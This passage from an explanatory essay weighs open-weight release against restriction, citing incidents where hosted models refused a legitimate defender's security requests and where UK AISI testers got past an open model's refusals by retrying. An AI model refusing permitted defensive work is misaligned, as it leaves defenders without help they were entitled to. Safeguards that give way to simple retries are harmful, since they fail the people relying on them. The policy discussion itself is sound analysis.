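- Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help.

The refusals were only partly the developers' choice. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made limits on cybersecurity abilities a condition of releasing American models.

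Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own servers. Commey suggests that a developer could help defenders without publishing more weights, either by giving trusted responders a private copy of a model or by offering an emergency mode that relaxes the safeguards for a particular investigation. Both options require someone to approve the responders before an attack.

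The Hugging Face incident shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender during a real attack, and that an open model can be good enough to use instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's security requests.

But we can't tell from two reports how often this happens, how long an exemption usually takes to get, or whether a closed model without safeguards would have done the job better. We also can't weigh the reports against the attacks that the same safeguards prevented, because an attacker who gives up usually leaves nothing to report.

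### The case for precaution

The strongest reason for restraint is that a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 4 if the model is harmless and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average. If the developer can find out whether the model is dangerous by waiting six months, and the delay reduces the benefit from 4 to 3, waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it is better to wait even though an immediate release would probably do good.

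A developer that publishes weights also can no longer monitor use or ban people, and the remaining safeguards may do little. They barely hindered UK AISI when it tested open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals with a few more attempts. The institute describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

One developer's restraint can also slow rivals that depend on distilling its best model.

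The argument from irreversibility weakens when a rival is about to publish something equivalent. In the example, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model after one month, waiting prevents only one month of harm, plus any extra harm a second open model would have caused. The developer also gives up less by waiting, because users can get most of the benefit from the rival's model.

### The case against one-sided restraint

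AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Others besides developers can also prevent harm. For example, security companies can fix flaws, and laboratories that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests.

The essay also objects to the dependence that restriction creates. If the best models are all closed, everyone else has to rent them from a few companies and accept their terms. When Fable was suspended, for example, a single government order led to customers worldwide losing the model within hours, which could not have happened if they had been running the weights themselves.

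Part of the essay's evidence is out of date. The essay said in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to maintain for cybersecurity now that Mythos Preview has found serious flaws in every major operating system and OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. The essay's argument about dependence doesn't rely on it.

Commercial motives are another reason for suspicion. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue whether or not it gives defenders extra time, so a developer may restrict its model for longer than safety requires. A company that wants to weaken a competitor or sell more chips may instead release weights too soon, since it doesn't bear the harm from the resulting misuse.

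Both sides could accept some of the same requirements. AI Frontiers would allow rules requiring developers to get an independent evaluation before release and record the reasons for their decision. Commey would want that record to name the groups a restriction is meant to delay, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and say which defences should be ready by then. The developer would review its decision whenever a rival published a comparable model. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant reconsidering the restrictions by September, when at least one open model was reportedly as good at building attack tools.
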